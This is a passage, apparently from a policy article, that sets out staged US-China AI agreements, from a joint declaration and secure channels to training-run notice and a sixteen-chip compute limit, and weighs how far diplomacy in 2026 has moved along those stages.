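1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centres, and announce major training runs in advance.
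3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They bring the full agreement into force, including the sixteen-chip threshold.

Two later stages would use the time gained to solve the safety problems and then develop superintelligence under international supervision.

Diplomacy in 2026 has produced small parts of the first two stages. The incident channel resembles the secure communications in stage two, but neither country has agreed to disclose its data centres or announce its training runs. Announcing the largest runs would be a realistic next step, close to the agreement Daley examines. It would affect only a few companies and would not require a search for small clusters.

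Moving slowly would let both countries test inspections while the stakes were lower. But chips would keep spreading and algorithms would keep improving, so by stage four, a limit of sixteen chips could be too high.
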